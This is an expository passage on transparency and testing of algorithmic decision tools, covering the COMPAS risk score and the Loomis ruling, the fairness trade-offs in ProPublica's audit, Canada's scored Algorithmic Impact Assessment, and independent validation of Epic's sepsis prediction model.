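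Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and could not check a secret calculation. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know whether the tool compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the scores.

In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal history that went into the score, even if he couldn't check how COMPAS combined them. The court said judges may consider COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, nor as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Judges must also explain which other factors support the sentence.

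The court required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to carry five warnings. The first is that the company treats its method as proprietary and does not disclose how it calculates the scores. The second is that the scores rest on group data and so cannot identify a particular high-risk individual. The third is that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The fourth is that studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The fifth is that the developer built COMPAS for decisions that corrections departments make after sentencing.

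A warning is a weak substitute for inspection, because a judge who reads it still doesn't know how much to doubt the score or in which direction it is likely to be wrong. The missing Wisconsin study would have been more useful, and the court could have made judges wait for it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had struggled to understand how COMPAS worked and had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

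Two differences between the cases partly explain the different rulings. Idaho's formula set the budget, and an official could depart from it only on appeal, whereas the Wisconsin judge could give other reasons for the sentence. The Idaho court also had years of evidence about how the state built its tool, while the Wisconsin court had almost none about how COMPAS was built. But this second difference is a result of secrecy. If a defendant must show that a score is unreliable before a court will question it, and needs the company's records to do so, the company can avoid scrutiny by withholding them.

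### Testing COMPAS without the company

Reporters did some of the testing that the court had not required. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues compared the scores with later arrest records. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend within two years.

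| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high risk score. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

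Northpointe's researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, replied in 2016 that the company's scores meant the same thing for both groups. Black and white defendants with high scores were about equally likely to reoffend, as the bottom row of the table suggests. On this view, a judge can interpret a score without knowing the defendant's race.

In 2019, Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, a mistake neither side noticed at first. It inflated the reoffending rates and the figures in the bottom row, but did not affect the error rates in the two rows above, so the central finding still held. Outside audits need checking too, and Barenstein could check this one because ProPublica had published its data.

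### Why the two measures conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe were each right about their own measure. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved that a tool generally cannot satisfy both measures when the groups have different base rates (the share of each group that reoffends).

Suppose a tool scores 100 people from each of two groups. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. In each group, the tool flags 60 per cent of the future reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend, so a flag indicates the same risk of reoffending in both groups.

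In group A the tool correctly flags 30 people. They make up 60 per cent of everyone flagged, so the tool flags 50 people in all, including 20 who will not reoffend. Those 20 are 40 per cent of the 50 harmless people in group A. In group B the tool flags 20 people, 12 of them correctly. The other 8 are 10 per cent of the 80 harmless people in group B, so a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

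Chouldechova expressed the relation in one equation. If p is the base rate, V the share of flagged people who reoffend, and T the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T

If V and T are the same for both groups, the group with the higher p has a higher false positive rate, unless the tool makes no mistaken flags. Flagging more harmless people in group B could raise its false positive rate to 40 per cent too. The tool would then flag 32 harmless people along with the 12 reoffenders, and only 27 per cent of its flags in group B would be correct.

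"Rigorous testing" can measure each kind of error, but it can't settle which inequality matters more. Someone has to choose, and access to the weights would not make the choice easier. New York City's rules for hiring software use another measure, the impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates. The base rates are also open to dispute. Researchers count arrests because they can't observe crimes, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the records overstate the difference in reoffending.

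### Two variables and a three-line rule

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether COMPAS was better than much simpler methods. They gave online volunteers short descriptions of 1,000 Broward County defendants, which included age, sex and criminal history but not race. Individual volunteers predicted reoffending correctly 62 per cent of the time on average. When 20 volunteers voted on each defendant, the majority was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS on the same people.

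Dressel and Farid then trained a simple statistical model on two variables, age and number of previous convictions. It was right in 66.8 per cent of cases, compared with 65.4 per cent for COMPAS on the full sample. The comparison between COMPAS and volunteers is less reliable than the one between COMPAS and the model. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found in 2020 that people did worse than algorithms when they were no longer told after each guess whether it was correct, and real judges rarely get such quick feedback.

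Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as a tool with 137 variables. Equivant objected that most of these belong to a separate assessment of a person's needs and that the risk score uses only six. It took this public dispute to establish how many inputs the score has. The smaller number makes COMPAS less mysterious, but it also makes the secrecy harder to justify.

Outsiders have still not settled how COMPAS uses its inputs, though anyone with the formula's weights could check. ProPublica reported that Black defendants tended to get higher scores even after it controlled for age, sex and criminal record. In 2020, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues argued that this analysis assumed the wrong relation between score and age, so the remaining racial difference might result from that assumption.

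In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued more broadly that developers should use models that people can read in the first place. Explanations added to an unreadable model are approximations, and one that matched the model perfectly would make the model redundant. Readable models also make it easier to catch mistyped inputs. Rudin found that they usually perform as well as complicated models when the data has meaningful variables, such as age and previous convictions, and developers have prepared it properly.

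Rudin's example was a rule a computer had learned from the Broward County data. It predicts a new arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts none. The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin proposed that nobody should use an unreadable model for a high-stakes decision when a readable one performs as well. A milder alternative would be to require developers to report how accurate the best readable model was. An agency could then test a vendor's claim that complexity is necessary.

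One reply is that accuracy sometimes matters more than readability. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors are right to use treatments nobody can explain, provided that trials have shown they work. If an unreadable model would save more patients, insisting on a readable one would lead to more deaths. Rudin's rule allows for this because it applies only where the two kinds of model perform equally well, but it leaves open who must prove that they do and how small a loss of accuracy matters.

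Images and language are harder cases for Rudin. A single pixel or word means little on its own, and short rules based on them perform badly. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that label an image by its similarity to parts of known examples, such as the head of a particular species of bird, and show which parts matched. These classifiers reveal more of their reasoning than an ordinary neural network does, but the measure of similarity is still learned by a network. No readable model matches the ability of general-purpose language models.

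Once the state released it, Idaho's formula was as readable as Rudin wants models to be, but it was still bad because the records behind it were faulty. People overseeing a readable model therefore still need to know where its numbers came from.

### Disclosing the system instead of the code

Tschider (2021), in *Beyond the "Black Box"*, proposed a way for companies to inform overseers while keeping their algorithms secret. She argued that trade secrecy suits modern AI firms because patents are hard to get, and that complex models which keep learning are inscrutable even to their makers, so any explanation would soon be out of date. In her view, overseers can learn more about safety and fairness from a company's choices about data, training and system design than from the algorithm. She therefore recommended a registration scheme, modelled partly on patents, in which companies disclose those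 choices and outsiders run black-box tests.

The Idaho evidence supports her on one point, since the data and the department's handling of them mattered more than the arithmetic. It also shows the limits of her proposal, because participants appealing a budget need to know what was wrong with that budget and cannot learn this from a registry entry about training data. The argument from inscrutability also does not apply to a weighted sum. Her scheme would let Equivant keep the COMPAS formula secret, even though an expert could probably read it in an afternoon. It would at least produce the validation data that the Wisconsin court lacked.

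Courts can also order companies to disclose secret code without making it public. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the makers of a program that analyses mixed DNA samples to let the defence's experts examine its source code under a protective order. Fernandez (2019) noted that American trade-secret law already permits limited disclosure in some settings, for example by whistleblowers, and suggested that a company might show sensitive details privately to a special master. Under European data protection law, courts or regulators weigh a claimed trade secret against a person's right to an explanation.

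A court can also let a formula stay secret but stop the government from relying on it. Houston's school district judged its teachers using confidential scores from the software company SAS, and the teachers could not check the calculations. In 2017 a federal judge let their due-process claim go forward and wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy while leaving the trade secrets intact. The district then agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. This approach protects the vendor's property and puts the risk of secrecy on the agency that chose to buy the product. It fits Idaho's experience with the Supports Intensity Scale, whose publisher withheld the manual from participants and lost the state as a customer.

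### Risk scores after Loomis

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, which left Wisconsin's system of warnings in force. The ruling did not affect the uses Northpointe had designed COMPAS for, such as planning treatment and supervision. Wisconsin's corrections department had adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012. Loomis challenged only the use of risk scores at sentencing, so a prisoner who objects to a score in a parole or supervision decision would have to bring a different case.

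Unlike COMPAS, some newer risk tools have public formulas. The Public Safety Assessment, which courts in many parts of the country use for pretrial release decisions, has nine factors with published weights. In 2018, Congress required the federal prison system to adopt a risk tool, and the Justice Department released the point values of the one it built, called PATTERN. A prisoner can calculate her own score and see which courses or good conduct would lower it.

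Publishing PATTERN has not ended the argument over whether it is fair. In a 2021 review for the Justice Department, researchers found that PATTERN overpredicted general reoffending for some groups of Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners. The department could adjust the tool and publish the change, but removing one kind of unequal error will usually worsen another as long as recorded rates of reoffending differ between groups.

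## Canada's rule for government systems: a scored risk assessment

The disputes in Idaho and Wisconsin reached a court only after officials had begun to rely on a secret formula. Canada's federal government tries to catch such problems before a system goes into use. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, with compliance required from April 2020. The directive is not a statute but an instruction from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees government administration. Departments must still follow it, unlike IEEE's recommendation, which is voluntary. The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after a fourth review, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

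The directive applies to technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement in an administrative decision, meaning an official's decision that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as deciding who may enter the country, who gets a benefit and whether a drug may go on sale. Partial automation counts too. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a tool that only summarises medical and service records for the employees who decide disability claims. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by pointing out, as the Wisconsin court did about COMPAS, that a human makes the final decision.

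### A right to look inside

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* deals with trade secrets at the point of purchase. A department that uses proprietary software must ensure that the government keeps the right to access and test it, including every released version, when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. The government may have outsiders do this, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the latest amendments, kept this right almost word for word.

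But the right belongs to the government, so a person who loses a benefit cannot use it to see how the software works, which Idaho's participants needed to do. The 2024 draft also dropped an earlier requirement to release source code that the government owned.

The directive requires departments to have the data and the model tested for accuracy and bias before launch, whether or not anyone can read the logic, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. IEEE, by contrast, treated testing as a substitute for inspection. But the draft sets no pass mark. It requires departments to develop "processes" for testing and leaves them to decide how many errors are too many.

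### From answers to a level

Other duties depend on a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The department fills it in when design begins, then again before launch to check that the answers describe the system it built, and publishes the second set of answers. The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

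| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The impact questions include how long a decision's effects last, whether they are reversible, and how much they could harm a person's rights, health or income. The data questions cover personal information, security classification and the number of sources.

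A further 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, are about mitigation. A department earns points for consulting people, keeping an audit trail, checking data quality and offering a way to appeal. If it earns at least 80 per cent of these points, which takes 62, it may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. With R for the risk points, the final percentage is

100 × R/169 without the deduction, or 100 × 0.85R/169 with it.

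A score of up to 25 per cent puts the system at Level I (little or no impact), up to 50 at Level II (moderate), up to 75 at Level III (high) and above 75 at Level IV (very high).

The deduction is all or nothing. A system with 149 risk points scores 88 per cent, well inside Level IV. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to just under 75 per cent and it drops to Level III, but with 61 its score doesn't change. The deduction also applies whether or not the mitigation addresses the risks that raised the score, so encrypting personal data can help to offset points given for an irreversible decision.

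The table shows the main duties at each level in the 2024 draft.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Explanation | General account of the system, published | Also individual reasons when the client loses out | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | Human | Human |
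| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of the programme, and a deputy head runs the department. At every level, clients get a plain-language notice that a system is involved, and at the higher levels the notice must direct them to the published explanation.

### A model that closes old claims

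Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the scoring works in practice. The department runs employment insurance, and new information about claimants leads to around 300,000 recalculations a year. During the pandemic the number rose above 1.7 million. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on an outcome. The model predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close the claims predicted to stay unchanged, subject to random spot checks, and send the rest to officers.

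The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire. Its answers earned 30 risk points.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Without the model, the service would be late or inefficient | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| The model supports an officer and does not decide alone | 2 |
| The effects are brief and reversible | 2 |
| Little or no impact in each of five areas, from rights to the environment | 5 |
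| The model uses personal information in decisions about the same people | 6 |
| It has several data sources and connects to other IT systems | 8 |
| Sensitivity, control and collection of the data | 4 |
| **Total** | **30** |

The model's connections to data sources and other systems therefore added more to the score than all five judgements about harm. The department's 29 mitigation points earned no deduction, and the result was Level I. At the time, Level I required a published general explanation but no notice, peer review, staff training or approval. Under the 2024 draft, it would also require a notice, training and an assistant deputy minister's approval. Thirty points out of today's maximum of 169 is 18 per cent, which is still Level I, but the current questionnaire is longer and would probably produce a higher total.

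Some of the department's answers are unconvincing. It gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog in answer to six different questions, including those asking it to justify its ratings for rights and for equality and dignity. It also cited a "rigorous approval process" by the Treasury Board Secretariat as a safeguard, but Level I required no such approval.

### The same model with hidden logic

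The department answered that the algorithm was not a trade secret and would not be difficult to interpret or explain. The second answer is doubtful, because a random forest can contain hundreds of trees, and the department also reported that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions.

If a vendor had supplied the model, kept it secret and admitted that nobody could interpret it, both answers would become "yes". The government's guidance gives the maximum points for each area but not the points for each answer, so it shows only the most that opacity could add. If opacity added all 15 points available for the algorithm, the total would be 45, or 27 per cent, just inside Level II. The real increase would almost certainly be smaller, because those 15 points also cover other questions, such as whether the model keeps learning or uses protected characteristics. With 12 extra points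 or fewer, the model would stay at Level I.

An opaque system can also lose mitigation points, because departments earn some for a system that can give reasons and for an audit trail that helps explain decisions. The employment insurance model had not earned these points. A project with stronger safeguards could lose its 15 per cent deduction without them. But opacity could not raise a system by more than one level, because the extra points and the lost deduction together total less than the 42 points that each level spans.

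Opacity matters more for the duties. From Level II upwards, a department must tell a client who loses a benefit the principal factors behind the system's output, such as the weights of certain factors. It may be unable to do this if it cannot inspect the model. At Levels III and IV it might offer the human official's reasons instead, though the draft also requires an explanation of how the system reached its output. At Level I clients get only the general explanation, so a department using a secret model with a low score would have little trouble complying.

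Opacity can also keep a score low because a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but not for risk questions, where a department that knows very little about a vendor's model may score lower than one that has investigated it.

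### Who checks the answers

Departments score themselves, and they need documentary evidence for their answers only if someone requests it. The main outside check is peer review. The 2024 draft extended the review from the system to the assessment and its supporting documents, so a reviewer could challenge an answer like the one about interpretability. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires reviewers to hold or be able to obtain the right security clearance, which should make it easier to show them confidential material. But peer review begins only at Level II, so a department that underestimates the risk enough to score Level I also avoids review by an expert who might have noticed the error.

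*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The assessment contained little about why the system might go wrong. It relied on yes-or-no answers to subjective questions, including whether the stakes were very high, with no room to elaborate. It covered only the general type of training data.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) addresses much of this and removes the question about high stakes. Departments must now explain why they chose their model, and say whether the training data represent the people it will affect and whether they have compared its performance across groups. They do not have to say whether they tried a simpler model, which Rudin would want to know. If performance differs between groups, the department itself answers a yes-or-no question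 about whether the difference is justified.

The public has a small part in Canada's process. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) had proposed that agencies open their assessments to public comment, followed by a period for challenges on due-process grounds. Canada's assessment awards up to 10 mitigation points for consultation. The employment insurance team consulted nobody outside the federal government, and missing the points for outside consultation did not change the system's impact level.

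### Gaps in coverage and the government's response

In November 2025 the government released its first register of federal AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. The government publishes impact assessments separately, on its *Open Government Portal*, where recent examples cover study permit extensions and facial recognition for passports. The register fields that Das and colleagues list do not include an impact assessment, so counting the systems that lack one requires matching the two collections by hand.

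Subtracting the published assessments from 409 would exaggerate the gap, because some entries are early projects and many internal tools have no part in an administrative decision. The directive also does not cover systems in test environments or those that departments developed or bought before April 2020, however much harm an old system might do. Das and colleagues argue that the register makes AI visible without helping anyone contest it, and object that it contains little about the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that these systems require of staff.

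During the third review, in 2022, the Government of Canada also identified "blind spots" in the directive as departments automated more services. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a staff paper that did not represent the government's official view, listed the timing of publication among the issues. If an assessment appears after launch, outsiders learn about the risks only once the design is fixed and clients may already have been harmed. Amendments in April 2023 required departments to publish the assessment before launch and extended the directive to internal services.

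The World Privacy Forum (2024) reported that the Treasury Board team called the questionnaire a work in progress. The 2025 amendments changed it again and, according to the government, strengthened senior officials' accountability and improved testing and monitoring. The draft would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct faults. Before launch, a senior official would also have to approve a summary of how the system is fair and effective and send it to the Treasury Board Secretariat. The secretariat could then object, but the summary would still come from the department whose system it describes.

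### Severity without frequency

A self-completed assessment is inexpensive, can begin before there is anything to test, and forces a department to name a responsible official and arrange a way to appeal. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper written while the form was still in development, adds that an assessment can serve as evidence of due diligence and so limit liability. That gives departments a reason to complete one, but not necessarily a reason to look hard for problems.

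An assessment can also reveal problems with the data behind a system without testing the system's outputs. Idaho's health department, for example, would have struggled to explain how its 733 usable records represented 3,600 people. Officials can also judge how badly a wrong decision would hurt someone without reading any code, but they cannot learn from a questionnaire how often the system makes that mistake. The risk management required by the European Union's AI Act and companies' risk frameworks for their most advanced models have the same limit unless someone adds measurements.

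Officials also cannot rate a harm they have not thought of. Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that there may be quite a lot of unforeseeable harms (testimony on openparliament.ca). He said many scandals involved results that no one would have wanted. More careful thought might have prevented some of them, but a department depends on monitoring after launch to catch the harms it could not foresee.

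In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues distinguish an ethical risk assessment from a narrower technical assessment of bias and argue that each depends on the other. The employment insurance case illustrates why. The department correctly identified the worst outcome, in which the model marks a claim as unchanged although the claimant is owed more. It then rated the economic impact as "little to no", on the grounds that the model identifies unchanged claims accurately "at a rate of 90%".

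That figure has two possible meanings. The model may correctly mark 90 of every 100 unchanged claims, which would tell us little about the people who are owed money. Or 90 of every 100 claims that it marks as unchanged may really be unchanged. In that case, about 100 of every 1,000 claims that the programme closes based on the model's output should have led to a different benefit, and some of those claimants would be losing money. The assessment does not give their number or the amounts. The department could find out by having officers recalculate a random sample of the claims marked as unchanged, which its spot checks may already do, and could then publish the results.

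## A hospital sepsis model tested from outside

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using a sepsis prediction model when researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published the kind of check on it that the Canadian assessment lacked. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment improves patients' chances of survival, but the early signs are hard to recognise.

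More than half of American hospitals and health systems use records software from Epic Systems. Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model from about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems and built it into that software, which made it easy for hospitals to adopt. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Karandeep Singh, who chaired a Michigan committee on machine learning, became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools performed. Epic told customers that the sepsis model was highly accurate, but nobody had validated it independently.

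The model's logic was probably not hard to read. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from a patient's record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. But outsiders could not read the documentation without a customer's access, and nobody could have worked out from the weights alone how many cases the model would miss.

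### What the Michigan team measured

Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published their test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They compared real patients' scores with what later happened to those patients, so they needed neither the model's formula nor the ability to run invented cases through it. The comparison covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. They found sepsis in 2,552 hospitalisations, or about 7 per cent, using criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

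Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The Michigan team measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* wrongly describes this result as 63 per cent effectiveness at detecting sepsis early; the model caught far fewer than 63 per cent of cases.

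The number of sepsis cases the model catches depends on the score at which the hospital sends an alert. Michigan used a score of 6. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at that threshold, the model flagged 33 per cent of patients with sepsis and correctly did not flag 83 per cent of those without it. The equivalent figures for every 1,000 hospitalisations are as follows.

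| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| Not flagged | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and doctors were already treating most of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics within three hours of onset. That is about 5 per 1,000 hospitalisations, or one for every 38 patients flagged. Another 18 per 1,000 had sepsis but got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics.

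### The dispute over the threshold

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many possible cases, and that a higher one would spare ward doctors and nurses many false alarms. The company also said that staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model.

A hospital committee had chosen the threshold for Michigan's real alerts, and it fell within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Raising it would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already caught only a third of the cases and would have caught even fewer. Epic's reply also doesn't explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC doesn't depend on any threshold.

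Epic has a stronger case about the 183. Whether helping 5 patients per 1,000 justifies 181 alerts depends on how much nursing time the alerts take and how many deaths they prevent, and the Michigan team measured neither. An Epic spokesperson cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Unless that study assigned patients at random, other improvements in care could explain the reduction.

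### Predicting sepsis after the doctor has noticed

The Michigan test could not show why the model did worse than Epic had reported. Singh based his explanation on knowledge of how Epic had developed the model. The company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, since its figures measured performance against a different definition of sepsis and its onset.

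In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing matters by scoring the same model in three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, always with an alert threshold of 6.

| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
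| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The good result in the first row includes credit for alerts about patients who already had sepsis. In the last row, the model did no better than guessing. Kamran and colleagues suspected that it relied on doctors' own decisions, because antibiotics were among its inputs. This is probably only part of the explanation, since they also built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop may be because little information is available early in a hospital stay.

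The strictest measure may be somewhat harsh, since a doctor who orders a routine blood test has not necessarily recognised sepsis. However, judging alerts against the formal definition is too lenient. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met a common research definition, Sepsis-3. An alert three hours before the patient met that definition would count as early in a validation study, but it would come four hours after the average time at which these clinicians recommended treatment.

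### The same model in other hospitals

A model's performance at one hospital does not establish how it will perform at another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a 2023 study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Patel and colleagues report that the AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. All nine were below Epic's range, so Michigan's result was not an exception.

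*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 15 per cent of sepsis cases within its six-hour window at two Houston emergency departments. Half of its correct alerts came after sepsis had begun.

Performance can also shift within a hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts as COVID-19 arrived. The model flagged 9 per cent of patients a day three weeks before a health system's first case and 21 per cent three weeks after. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. The researchers did not check whether the extra alerts were correct. Some may have been, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

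### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, so the 2021 figures no longer describe its current product. They still matter to many hospitals, because more than 100 organisations were using the original in August 2025. At that time, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the new version, which combines many small decision trees and is therefore harder to interpret than a weighted sum. Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

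*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, covering 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. The researchers set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
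|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better everywhere. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to outsiders' findings. Epic changed the definition of sepsis and added local training when it switched to the less readable tree-based model, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the trees. The gain is therefore not clear evidence against Cynthia Rudin's preference for readable models.

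A hospital cannot simply use another's threshold. A score of 35 catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases in Cleveland but would catch fewer in Ann Arbor, where staff need to act on a score of 14 to catch the same share. The 60 per cent figure also overstates the model's performance in Michigan. The new model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30 per cent of Michigan's cases. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42 per cent.

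The weakness over timing now seems smaller. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy silently at Mass General Brigham, so its scores could not influence treatment. Its AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 and did not drop when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. It fell to 0.75, still far better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. Under the two other sepsis definitions they tested, the overall AUC was 0.85 and 0.94, so a vendor could honestly advertise quite different figures for the same model.

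False alarms remain a problem, and the measured rate depends on whether the model is judged by patient or by hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version, without local training, at the Tufts hospitals near Boston in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one, when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one, when they judged the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to silence repeat alerts for some hours. At Tufts, an eight-hour silence lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could suppress a later, correct one.

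### Drugs that nobody could explain

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London used the history of medicine to defend treatments that have been tested but not explained. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argued that what medicine knows about causes is often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation is a poor guide to whether a treatment helps. For example, there was a convincing rationale for using drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, but a trial in the late 1980s found that some of these drugs increased deaths.

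An obvious objection to treating software like a drug is that a pill has the same contents in every hospital, while a sepsis model's inputs depend on what local staff record and when. The vendor can also change the formula without changing the product's name. Some knowledge of how the model works helps here. Anyone who knew that the first version used antibiotics as an input could have predicted that it would appear to perform best where doctors were already treating sepsis early, and that it would help least there.

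Drugs vary in their effects too, and London wanted developers to confine a system to the uses for which they had validated it. His argument still holds if "validated" means that the current version was recently tested in the hospital using it. That standard is stricter than the one drug makers face, but hospitals have the records needed to meet it. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals run any such model silently before staff see its alerts.

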